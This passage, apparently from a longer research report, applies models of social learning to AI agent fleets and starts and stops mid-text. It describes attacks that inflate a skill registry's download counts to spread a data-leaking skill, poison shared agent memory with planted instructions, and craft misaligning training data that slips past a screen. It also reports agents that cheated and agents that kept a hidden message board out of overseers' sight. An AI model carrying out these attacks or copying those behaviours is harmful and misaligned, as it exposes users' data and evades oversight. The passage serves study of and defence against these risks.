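| 90% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% | 90% |

An exploiter loses few learners by being useless. At equal weights, a demonstrator with a success score of zero and 100 fake followers still attracts 50% of learners. The timing of the fake followers matters much more. If 900 real learners have already chosen, and the exploiter has its fair share of them, adding 100 fake followers gives it only about 10% of later learners. New registries and newly formed fleets are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

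### How people respond to attention counts

The urn model assumes that learners use the count no matter what produced it. Brand and colleagues tested whether people are more selective. They put 269 people into groups of up to ten for a quiz of 100 two-choice questions. Participants could answer for themselves or copy a groupmate. During the first forty questions, some groups saw only random ID numbers when choosing whom to copy, while others saw scores. For the last sixty, participants who wanted to copy could choose to see either how often others had copied each groupmate earlier or one other kind of information. The table converts the published estimates into probabilities, with 89% intervals.

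| Information in the first part | Alternative to the count in the second part | Chance of choosing the count |
|---|---|---|
| Random IDs | Random IDs | 83% (45–97%) |
| Scores | Random IDs | 96% (79–99%) |
| Scores | Scores | 3% (0.4–14%) |

People relied on the count when it reflected earlier scores and ignored it when they could see the scores directly. Brand and colleagues predicted that people would have no preference for a count based on random IDs, and found no strong evidence of one. But the interval in that row is wide enough to include a strong preference for the worthless count. These participants had also seen for themselves that the earlier choices were based on ID numbers, whereas an exploiter's targets would usually have no way of knowing what a count was based on.

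The price of success information also matters. In a pilot study in Finland, participants who had to pay to see it used prestige as often as when prestige was the only information available. Brand and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Atkisson and colleagues, in which people designing an artefact relied on how long others had supposedly viewed each demonstrator. They used these invented viewing times as often as real scores. However, the scores appeared only in the last set of trials, so participants may have grown used to relying on viewing times.

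In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effects of false popularity in the Music Lab market described earlier. They inverted the download counts in some worlds, so the least popular song appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

A single false vote can have a lasting effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave some new comments on a social news site one positive or one negative vote. A false positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Other users corrected the false negative votes. On that site, an exploiter would have gained more from voting up its own comments than from voting down its rivals'.

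People in these experiments had a good chance to notice poor quality. Music Lab participants could listen to a song before downloading it, and people reading a comment could see the whole comment. Someone installing software often sees little more than a description and a download count.

### Faked downloads in a registry of agent skills

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's computer. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as managing a calendar. Anyone can publish one, and skills with more downloads appear higher in search results.

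Security researchers have inflated this count at least twice. In January 2026, when the assistant was called Clawdbot, Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill with a backdoor and requested its download page in a loop until the counter passed 4,000. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the registry didn't check for repeated downloads by the same person. Developers in seven countries then installed the skill.

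By March, ClawHub's normal download route limited repeat requests, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a way around this. The security company's researchers found that anyone could call an internal function that increased the download counter without these limits. They published an Outlook integration skill that secretly reported each user's name and domain, then sent more than 20,000 requests to raise its count. The skill reached the top of its category within minutes and ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities over the next six days. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report.

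Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the planted one and explained that it had the highest score. The registry based that score on both how well a skill's description matched the request and how many downloads it had. An agent relying on the score can therefore believe it is copying quality when it is partly copying popularity.

The case shows that an exploiter could fake the count and that people and at least one agent chose the skill afterwards. It doesn't show how much the fake count contributed to those choices, because Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest count. The 3,900 runs also include repeated runs by the same users. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving agents the same list of skills many times and randomly assigning the download counts.

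### Using standing from another field

An exploiter can earn its standing honestly in one field and then use it in another. According to Henrich and colleagues, prestigious people's opinions carry extra weight even on topics far outside their expertise. People copy just as broadly when they adopt a successful farmer's sacrifices along with his methods. In a fleet, an agent could build a record on easy formatting tasks and then recommend a security setting, and checking its record for fraud would find nothing wrong.

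People resist irrelevant prestige to some extent. Brand and colleagues report that volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, nominated the member with the highest quiz score to answer bonus questions, rather than the most respected member. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, found that quiz players preferred to copy people who had earned prestige on the same topic. But when the only alternative was a random ID number, they used prestige from a different topic, so irrelevant prestige may still influence learners who have nothing better to go on.

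Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested a similar weakness in language models. They gave twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, questions from nine tasks covering science, logic and the lengths of lines drawn in text. Each model first answered alone. If it answered correctly, they asked it the question again in a fresh context and included answers from seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that letter.

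Without any labels, models switched 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", and fell to 6.2% when it described them as lacking this status. These figures come from prompts that didn't mention the model's own status. Like the "senior analyst" label in Magistrali and Shani's experiment, the credential was text the model couldn't verify. It was also largely irrelevant, because a safety audit doesn't test whether an agent can solve a logic puzzle. The fact that disagreeing peers have passed an audit doesn't justify abandoning a correct answer, although one could defend distrusting "unaligned" peers on the grounds that they might lie.

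Group membership had a similar effect. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled its peers as members of the same group or the other one. The two groups were AI and human, the model's own family and GPT models, or Blue and Green. In further tests, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer.

| Peers giving the wrong answer | All seven agree | One peer with the same label is right | One peer with the other label is right |
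|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Safety credential | 23.5% | 20.6% | 35.8% |

A correction from an outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. The effect was larger when credentials were involved. A correct answer from an uncredentialed peer raised the error rate from 23.5% to 35.8%. In Solomon Asch's classic version of this experiment, which tested people, one dissenter who gave the right answer instead cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An exploiter of AI models could therefore gain both by claiming a credential and by labelling honest critics as outsiders.

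Even meaningless labels could make models less likely to follow a group. Models accepted wrong answers from the other colour group only 4.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any unanimous group without credentials. Human majorities were an exception. Models followed them 11.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to take human input seriously, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human.

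Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Soffer and colleagues didn't test credentials with reasoning, so we don't know whether it would help there too. The models were much weaker than the best current ones and saw their peers' answers only once. The experiment is good evidence that labels can change what a model copies, but the rates may not apply to stronger agents that reason and can question one another.

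### Professing what one does not practise

Language lets a demonstrator recommend something it doesn't believe. A prestigious forager could tell rivals that a poisonous mushroom is delicious without harming himself. Henrich (2009), in *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion*, argued that learners can protect themselves by giving more weight to actions that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the professed belief. He called these actions **credibility-enhancing displays**. If the forager eats the mushroom himself, he probably thinks it is safe. Henrich used the same idea to explain why sacrifices and painful rituals help religious beliefs spread.

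Vaid's cheating experiments fit this pattern, since a message from the cheater recommending its approach added almost nothing to the effect of seeing its accepted code. But this is weak evidence that agents trust actions over words, because nearly all the agents cheated even without the message, so it could hardly have increased cheating.

It is less clear what would count as a credibility-enhancing display for an AI agent. Using the recommended tool is the closest equivalent to eating the mushroom, but it is good evidence only if a harmful tool would also harm the demonstrator. Silverfort's skill sent information to its own publisher, who could have run it repeatedly without losing anything. Even a tool that wrecked the demonstrator's computing environment might not deter an exploiter, who could start a new copy of the agent in another environment.

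Using a lot of computing power doesn't solve the problem either, because the expense is the same whether or not the agent believes what it recommends. It mainly shows that the operator has money and wants others to follow the advice. Henrich's argument requires an action that is more burdensome for the insincere than for the sincere.

A deposit that the operator loses if the recommendation proves bad would meet this requirement. Suppose a false recommendation earns an exploiter 100 units, and an independent checker examines one recommendation in twenty and always recognises a bad one. The exploiter loses a twentieth of the deposit on average, so a deposit of more than 2,000 units makes lying unprofitable. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of the good recommendations it examines, an honest operator who posts 2,000 units loses only one unit on average.

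The deposit makes occasional checks more effective but can't replace them, and someone has to estimate how much an exploiter could gain. An exploiter who expected to steal a large company's passwords might think it worth losing 2,000 units to be believed.

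## What travels along with copied work

Researchers in cultural evolution call it **hitchhiking** when a useless or harmful trait spreads along with a useful one, as the successful farmer's sacrifices to the spirits did. *Model 4* of Mesoudi's online tutorial gives the example of a footballer's tattoos, which can spread in the same way. An exploiter can use hitchhiking without faking a score or a reputation, by doing good work and attaching something else to it.

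### Mesoudi's simulation

Mesoudi simulates 10,000 agents with two traits each. For the first trait, agents with variant A earn 1 + *s*, and agents with variant B earn 1. The second trait, X or Y, has no effect on payoffs. The linkage parameter *L* is the probability that, at the start, an agent with A gets X and an agent with B gets Y. Otherwise, X and Y are equally likely. In each later generation, every agent picks a demonstrator with probability proportional to the demonstrator's payoff and copies both traits.

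In the main run, 1% of agents start with A, *s* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.9. About 95% of the A users therefore have X, compared with 5% of the other agents. Within 150 generations, A spreads to the whole population and X to nearly all of it. X only drifts at random when *L* is 0, and neither trait increases when *s* is 0, even with strong linkage.

Since X does not affect payoffs, its share among A users stays on average at the original 95% while they take over, and this becomes its share of the whole population. A larger *s* speeds up the takeover but does not change X's final share. Linkage is complete if a single agent invents the useful method, because all later copies trace back to that agent. An exploiter that invents a good method can therefore attach other material to it, and that material will spread with the method.

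A harmful trait can hitchhike too, a case Mesoudi leaves as an exercise. Suppose A adds 0.1 to an agent's payoff and X subtracts 0.02. If all the original A users have X, both traits spread to everyone, since agents with both earn 1.08 and the rest earn 1. With *L* at 0.9, a few A users lack X, earn 1.10 and eventually replace the others. But X first climbs from 6% of the population to about 73%, and takes about 160 generations to fall back below half.

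Harm slows a trait's spread only if it lowers the visible payoff. If a coding method skips a security check and the score doesn't measure security, the omission spreads as easily as a neutral trait.

Learners can break the link by taking different habits from different demonstrators. With complete linkage and the other settings from the main run, X ends at about 63% if learners take the second trait from a separately chosen demonstrator 1% of the time, and at about 14% if they do so 5% of the time. Copying everything from one demonstrator saves effort, though, because the learner doesn't have to work out which habits matter.

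### Shared memories of past work

A record in a shared memory combines habits in the same way, since an agent that retrieves a past solution gets all its steps at once. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, tested this with a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. Its memory held 110 records of supposedly successful tasks. Ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, and were labeled validated and safe. Srivastava and He had worded these unsafe records to resemble common requests. Across twelve ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9% of the memory. The test counted which records the agent retrieved, but not whether it then followed them.

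In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text through to its effect on an agent's behaviour. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks, such as handling email or payments, and saved each session to one of five memory systems. One document or message in the first task contained a planted instruction. The table shows what happened to that instruction.

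| Memory system | Runs in which the instruction entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Retrievals that included later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 38% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 18% |

The systems differed mostly in what they retrieved. Graphiti, for example, stored the full text, but its search returned short facts about how things were related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, these facts didn't include the instruction. Mem0 used a language model to extract facts from each session before saving them, which may be why the instruction often wasn't saved.

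The last column matters for cleanup because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of having done so, which then looks like a precedent. Deleting the original entry leaves these copies in place. Copies were more common when an automated process had refined the planted text for each memory system, and agents then acted on the instruction in 9% to 46% of later tasks. These experiments used a single agent over many sessions, but in a fleet with shared memory, the later sessions could belong to other agents.

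Agents reused the planted text less often when their memory already held many harmless conversations. With about 48 of these in memory, agents acted on the planted text in at most 5% of later tasks, and Letta's agents never did. However, 45% of Memora runs included at least one later task in which the agent acted on it.

Planted memories also had less effect on unrelated tasks. In the agent tasks of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), memory searches returned planted entries 94–98% of the time when the task was close to the exploiter's goal and 13–18% when it was not. When agents retrieved an entry during a closely related task, they used it 60–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most about 24% in MemoryDojo's unrefined attacks. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and planted texts, so neither rate can replace a measurement on the fleet in question. Dash, Ge and colleagues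 (2026) report in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit, though that readiness is part of what makes a shared memory useful.

A memory can mislead agents even if every record in it is genuine. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 pairs of clean and manipulated cases for *MemForm*. Some manipulations added false evidence, but others changed only which true successes the memory kept, the circumstances they came from, or the order in which the agent merged them into general rules. Every kind could change the behaviour of language-model agents. For instance, a shortcut that is safe on a test server could become a general rule if the memory kept only successes from test servers. Checking records one at a time would not catch this. The researchers controlled the selection and order themselves, so their results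 don't show how easily an outsider could control them. The defences they tested helped only partly.

### Training on the best outputs

A developer who trains agents only on high-scoring outputs is using success copying, with each training run as a generation. Suppose that a habit appears in a share *p* of the outputs, and that outputs with the habit pass the filter 1 + *s* times as often as the others. Its share of the training data is then

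*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

The same formula describes payoff-based copying in *Model 4*. If the new agents show the habit as often as their training data does, each round multiplies the habit's odds by 1 + *s*.

A stricter filter makes small advantages count for more. Suppose scores are normally distributed, a habit raises them by half a standard deviation, and 1% of outputs have the habit at first. The developer keeps every output above a fixed score.

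| Share of ordinary outputs that pass | How much more often outputs with the habit pass | Rounds until most outputs have it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 15 |
| 10% | 2.2 times | 6 |
| 1% | 3.4 times | 4 |

Copying good work can also copy other habits in the same outputs. An exploiter who plants an agent that does slightly better work than its peers can therefore give that agent's other habits a larger share of the training data than of the fleet's output. With the strictest filter in the table, an agent that writes 1% of the outputs would supply about 3% of the training data. A developer who reads those outputs might spot an unsafe shortcut, but some traits are not visible in the text.

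### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In **subliminal learning**, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their method and repeats part of it. A "teacher" model receives an instruction, such as to love owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes answers that contain anything other than numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name owls more often than one trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

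Cloud and colleagues studied animal preferences and misaligned behaviour, using computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker for Gemma and almost absent for Ministral, and students became less likely to choose a few of the animals their teachers favoured. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the biased number lists from the ordinary ones, but it did barely better than chance.

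In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that more complex traits can also pass to student models. The students learned from answers to unrelated questions in the letter-counting experiment and from number lists in the other two experiments.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95% | 60% | 27% before training |
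| Answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | 96% | 24% | 0% when it contains a man's name |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game against a computer | nearly 100% | 58% | 11% before training |

The letter-counting student learned from the teacher's text alone. In the other two rows, the students also had the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which hold far more information than the text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only text for the French trait, they needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time. Agents that copy text from a public page don't have these probabilities, but a developer training one of its own models on another often has them.

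**Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model.** When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the possible explanation that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has nearly the same effect as the teacher's instruction. A different base model may not represent the trait in the same way. A single direction doesn't fully explain the effect, because the letter-counting students generalised better than models that Dubiński and colleagues steered along one direction.

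The shared-base rule has exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. It also discusses phantom transfer, in which a preference crosses between models through answers to ordinary questions, even after a filter has removed visible references to it. Later studies attributed phantom transfer to faint traces of the preference that people and language models can often find in the text.

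If all the agents in a fleet run on one model, they meet the shared-base condition. But in these experiments a biased teacher produced all the training data, whereas a single planted agent would normally supply only a small part of a fleet's training data. The experiments therefore don't measure how much influence such an agent would have.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found that the student's preference for wolves reached 50% when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but stayed at or below 20% with other prompts.

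Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the best learning rate for each method. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights therefore offers some protection, but a developer with a large dataset can't rely on it, because it also transferred the preference when the student had far more data. The finding about prompts suggests that an evaluator should test for inherited traits under the system prompts used in the agents' training, as well as under new ones.

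Rewriting the training data is not a reliable fix. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a biased teacher passed on a preference for tigers through ordinary text it had paraphrased. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing written reasoning did not reliably remove the teacher's trait while preserving what the student was supposed to learn.

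An exploiter can also write training data that has a visible meaning but looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a screening system similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the screening system, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that harmful data can pass a screen, but it doesn't show how often an outside exploiter would succeed.

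### Speed, visibility and reversal

The three channels of copying differ in how quickly a planted trait spreads and in what a developer can do afterwards.

| Channel | When others copy the trait | How visible the copying is | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs in context | As soon as they read it | Complete logs show the text and who read it | Remove the text and anything agents wrote after copying it |
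| Shared memory | When a later task retrieves it | Entries and searches are open to inspection, but rewriting can hide an entry's origin | Delete the original and every entry derived from it |
| Training | After the next training run, in all agents that use the new model | The trait may be undetectable even in the training data | Return to an earlier model or train again without the suspect data |

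Deleting text may not be enough if agents still have a reason to write it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used filenames as a hidden message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI cleared the board without knowing it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again.

A trait can also move from a fast channel into a slow one. Suppose an agent copies a planted habit from a page, completes its task and saves the solution in a shared memory. Another agent retrieves the solution and earns a high score, and the developer adds its transcript to the training data. Deleting the page then would not remove the habit from the next model. Anderson notes that at least some OpenAI models encountered the message board during training. He doesn't expect a large effect from this incident, but warns that repeated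 incidents could strengthen the tendency from one generation of models to the next if they reach training data.

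## Whether copiers learn to judge their sources

Most of the attacks described so far would fail against agents that could tell whom to believe. People have dealt with liars for as long as they have had language, yet they get much of their knowledge from others. Some researchers think this is because evolution made people good at judging what others tell them, while others think it made people willing to copy what they cannot judge.

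### Two accounts of human trust

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners benefit from true information, while speakers benefit from whatever message has the desired effect, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to judge messages, which they call **epistemic vigilance**, evolved together with the ability to communicate. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the paper, developed the argument in a 2020 book.

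Vigilance differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people feel safe partly because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. A speaker's manner helps them little, because even trained observers are bad at using it to detect lies, including lies told by three-year-olds.

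Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich point out that much useful knowledge is too complicated for a learner to check. For example, a 2011 review by Rendell and colleagues describes food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating toxic fish. People first learn the taboos from their families and later refine what they know by consulting prestigious members of the community. A taboo protects a woman whether or not she knows why it works, and testing it herself could poison her. In Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's account, copying without full understanding benefits people on average, but it also spreads harmful customs.

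### Evidence that separates them

Both accounts predict that people prefer competent demonstrators, so evidence of that preference doesn't help decide between them. The accounts differ more over what people do when they are contradicted or cannot judge for themselves. If vigilance is strong, people should keep their own beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers a good argument. If evolution favoured copying without understanding, people should adopt procedures they cannot explain, and harmful customs should persist where the harm is hard to trace.

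In a version of Asch's conformity experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over a series of false answers from others. But Rendell and colleagues report that young children also imitate irrelevant actions indiscriminately. These findings are compatible because a child can check what it sees but may not know which steps of an unfamiliar procedure matter.

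Children prefer kind people before they understand deception. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred a benevolent speaker's testimony to a malevolent one's. Children did not understand until about age four that what a known liar had told them was false. A learner at the earlier stage has some protection against openly hostile sources, but not against a liar who seems friendly.

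One line of evidence that people are gullible has weakened. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told people that invented statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", were true or false. People distracted while hearing that a statement was false tended to remember it as true, which suggested that the mind accepts claims first and rejects them afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any use for knowing that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson and colleagues later found that the effect disappeared for statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

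Adults also copy less than blind copiers would. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes several research groups have found that people copy less than would maximise their payoffs. In the online quiz run by Brand and colleagues, 68 of 225 participants never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. But participants could easily try the questions themselves, and their groupmates had no reason to lie. Copying too little could reflect overconfidence as easily as vigilance, and it doesn't show that people can spot a liar.

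The two accounts come closest to agreeing on how ideas spread through whole populations. Sperber and colleagues write that vigilance works best in conversation and becomes "short-sighted" on a larger scale. People rarely notice when a hundred supporters of a claim all got it from one source. They also often overlook how errors build up as a claim passes from person to person. If each person passes it on correctly 95% of the time, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten retellings unchanged. Reputations spread in the same way, often among people who have never met the person concerned.

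Both accounts therefore predict that people will be vulnerable to an exploiter who fakes a majority or a download count. Fleets of agents may be even more vulnerable, because agreement among agents that run on the same model is poor independent evidence. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

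### Learners that check what they copy

In Rogers's model, copiers do no better in the end than individual learners, partly because they keep whatever they copy. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) introduced a **critical learner**, which copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory.

*Model 18* simulates this with a baseline payoff of 1 and a bonus of 1 for the right behaviour. Individual learning reduces the payoff by 0.2 and succeeds half the time. The environment has a 10% chance of changing each generation, which makes every old behaviour wrong. In a population of critical learners, a copied behaviour is right about 82% of the time. The other 18% of learners notice that the behaviour they copied is wrong and try to learn the right one themselves, and half of them succeed. As a result, 91% acquire the right behaviour,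 and the average payoff is 1.87, compared with 1.3 for individual learners.

Critical learners took over almost the whole population in this simulation and again in *Rogers' paradox*, where individual learning always succeeded but used up 90% of the benefit. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying. They also found that other strategies can displace critical learning only if copying is very inaccurate or uses up much more of the benefit than individual learning does, or if the environment changes very often.

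The critical learner has to know whether a copied behaviour works. Rendell and colleagues point out that a farmer deciding whether to plant potatoes like everyone else won't know the result for months. An AI agent can find out immediately whether copied code runs, but it may never find out whether the code leaks data.

An exploiter adds a further difficulty by choosing behaviours that pass the check. Suppose that planted agents, which always show a wrong behaviour, make up a share *f* of the demonstrators, and that a learner notices a wrong behaviour with probability *d*. Let *p* be the chance of success when learning alone and *v* the chance that the environment stays the same. If a share *q* of the honest agents behave correctly, a learner copies a right behaviour with probability *v*(1 − *f*)*q*. Otherwise, it still ends up right with probability *dp*, by noticing the error and then finding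 the answer. The population settles at

*q* = *dp* / (1 − *v*(1 − *f*)(1 − *dp*))

The table uses the values from *Model 18*.

| Planted share of demonstrators | Right in the end if the check catches every error | If it catches half | If it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 77% | 34% |
| 10% | 84% | 64% | 22% |
| 20% | 78% | 54% | 16% |

A check that misses half of all errors does about as much damage as replacing a fifth of the demonstrators with planted agents. The frequency of the right behaviour cannot fall below the product *dp*. If the planted behaviour always passes the check, *dp* is zero and the right behaviour eventually disappears.

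### A tournament without liars

Copying can succeed with much less checking if the demonstrators have already selected which behaviours to perform. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition that offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy in a simulated world and received 104 entries. The world had 100 possible behaviours, a few with high payoffs and most with low ones, and any payoff could change over time.

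In each round, an agent made one of three moves. It could innovate, which revealed the true payoff of a random behaviour it didn't know. It could observe, which gave it an imperfect report of another agent's current behaviour and its payoff. Or it could exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by exploiting. They died at random, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the offspring that replaced the dead.

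The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing, although innovating took no more time and the organisers had expected a mixture of the two to do best. When they changed the strategy so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists. Copying did better than innovating even when it often produced errors, and even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

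Copying won because agents performed the best behaviour they knew. In the tournament's payoff distribution, if a random behaviour is worth 1 on average, the best of two is worth 1.5 and the best of three about 1.83. An agent that copied a demonstrator with three known behaviours therefore benefited from that demonstrator's selection without doing any itself. Copying did badly in a version of the simulation where agents did not select their best behaviour to perform.

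Agents could not identify one another, so the best strategies did not choose whom to copy, but they did choose when to learn and how long to trust what they had learned. They concentrated their learning in periods when payoffs had fallen. The winner also discounted old information. For example, if the average payoff is 1 and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing per round, the winner would value a behaviour at only 4.2 if it had a payoff of 10 when the agent last saw it twenty rounds ago.

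**None of the demonstrators had a motive to mislead.** Each agent earned exactly the payoff of the behaviour it displayed, so displaying a bad one reduced its own earnings. An exploiter in a fleet can display one behaviour and profit from another. Suppose some demonstrators are planted to display a worthless behaviour, and copiers must use whatever they copy. If honest demonstrators show the best of three behaviours, copying still beats trying something at random as long as fewer than about 45% of demonstrators are planted. If the planted behaviour instead loses the copier 10 units, the limit falls to about 7%.

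A second tournament strengthened the case for copying where knowledge accumulates. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament in which strategies also decided when to improve behaviours that agents already knew. Agents converged on a few successful behaviours, and the improved versions had higher payoffs, which favoured blind copying and "hyper-credulity". This supports Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's argument, since an agent working alone can hardly match a method that many others have improved. A fleet that keeps improving a shared library of skills is in a similar position, so it may benefit the most from trusting the library but also suffer the most harm if someone corrupts it.

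### What could replace natural selection

The argument that humans are vigilant about their sources relies on a long history in which gullible listeners lost out. AI agents have no such history, although they have learned from a great deal of text about deception. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported that all the models it tested knew in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but tended not to act on this knowledge unless prompted.

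Training is the closest substitute for natural selection. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people don't need a separate evolved instinct for each of the 26 or more copying strategies researchers have described, because a general tendency to repeat what brought rewards can explain many of them. Scott-Phillips (2022) makes the related point that being prone to copy in some way is not the same as having evolved to do so. If people can learn from rewards whom to copy, an AI agent presumably could too. But the agent would have to meet liars in training and lose reward for believing them. If all its peers in training were honest, it would learn to trust them by the same process. Anthropic notes that most applications test models on following instructions, which gives them little experience of exploitative senders.

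**Experience in deployment** can help only if an agent discovers the deception and remembers who was responsible. An agent without lasting memory, like those on the wiki, could pass on the lesson only by writing it where others might read it. A shared memory would preserve such lessons, but it can also preserve planted records.

Operators also apply a kind of selection when they replace agents that perform poorly. They can easily see that a suspicious agent is slow, but they may never learn that a trusting one has been giving away passwords. Choosing agents by visible performance could therefore make a fleet more credulous. An operator who tests agents one at a time in a mixed group, then fills the fleet with the winner, could also end up with too few agents that find things out for themselves. In the first tournament, the strategies that won when competing with others tended to earn less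 when every agent used them, because they relied on others to discover new behaviours.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could spot an unreliable source without a warning. In each episode, a Claude model acting as the listener made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models. Each scout reported on part of that world, such as the speed of one route, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied about facts that mattered to the decision, at a fixed rate throughout the episode.

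The overlap let listeners identify the liar. Suppose scouts A and B disagree about the speed of a road. The listener knows one of them is wrong, but not which. If A later disagrees with C about another road, A is the likely liar. Anthropic compared the models with a simple policy that averaged all reports and with one that ignored the liar once it had contradicted two other scouts.

Newer models came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Stronger models can therefore show some vigilance without being told to.

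A real exploiter could make the task harder than the scripted liar did, which lied at a constant rate. A strategic liar could tell the truth until a decision was valuable enough to justify losing the listener's trust. Two liars who coordinated their reports could also make the rule work against an honest scout, because the listener would see two sources contradicting one.

### Facts that only one member knows

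In Anthropic's other experiment, no agent lied, and the groups needed to believe claims that only one member made. Four agents running on the same model discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual members should have outweighed them. Psychologists call this kind of task a **hidden profile**.

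Suppose all four members of a group know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B, and each member also knows a further strength of B that the others do not. Each member sees three strengths for A and two for B. They will find that B has five strengths only if they share what they know.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often most of the group voted for the better option. The table compares the results with those of the scout experiment.

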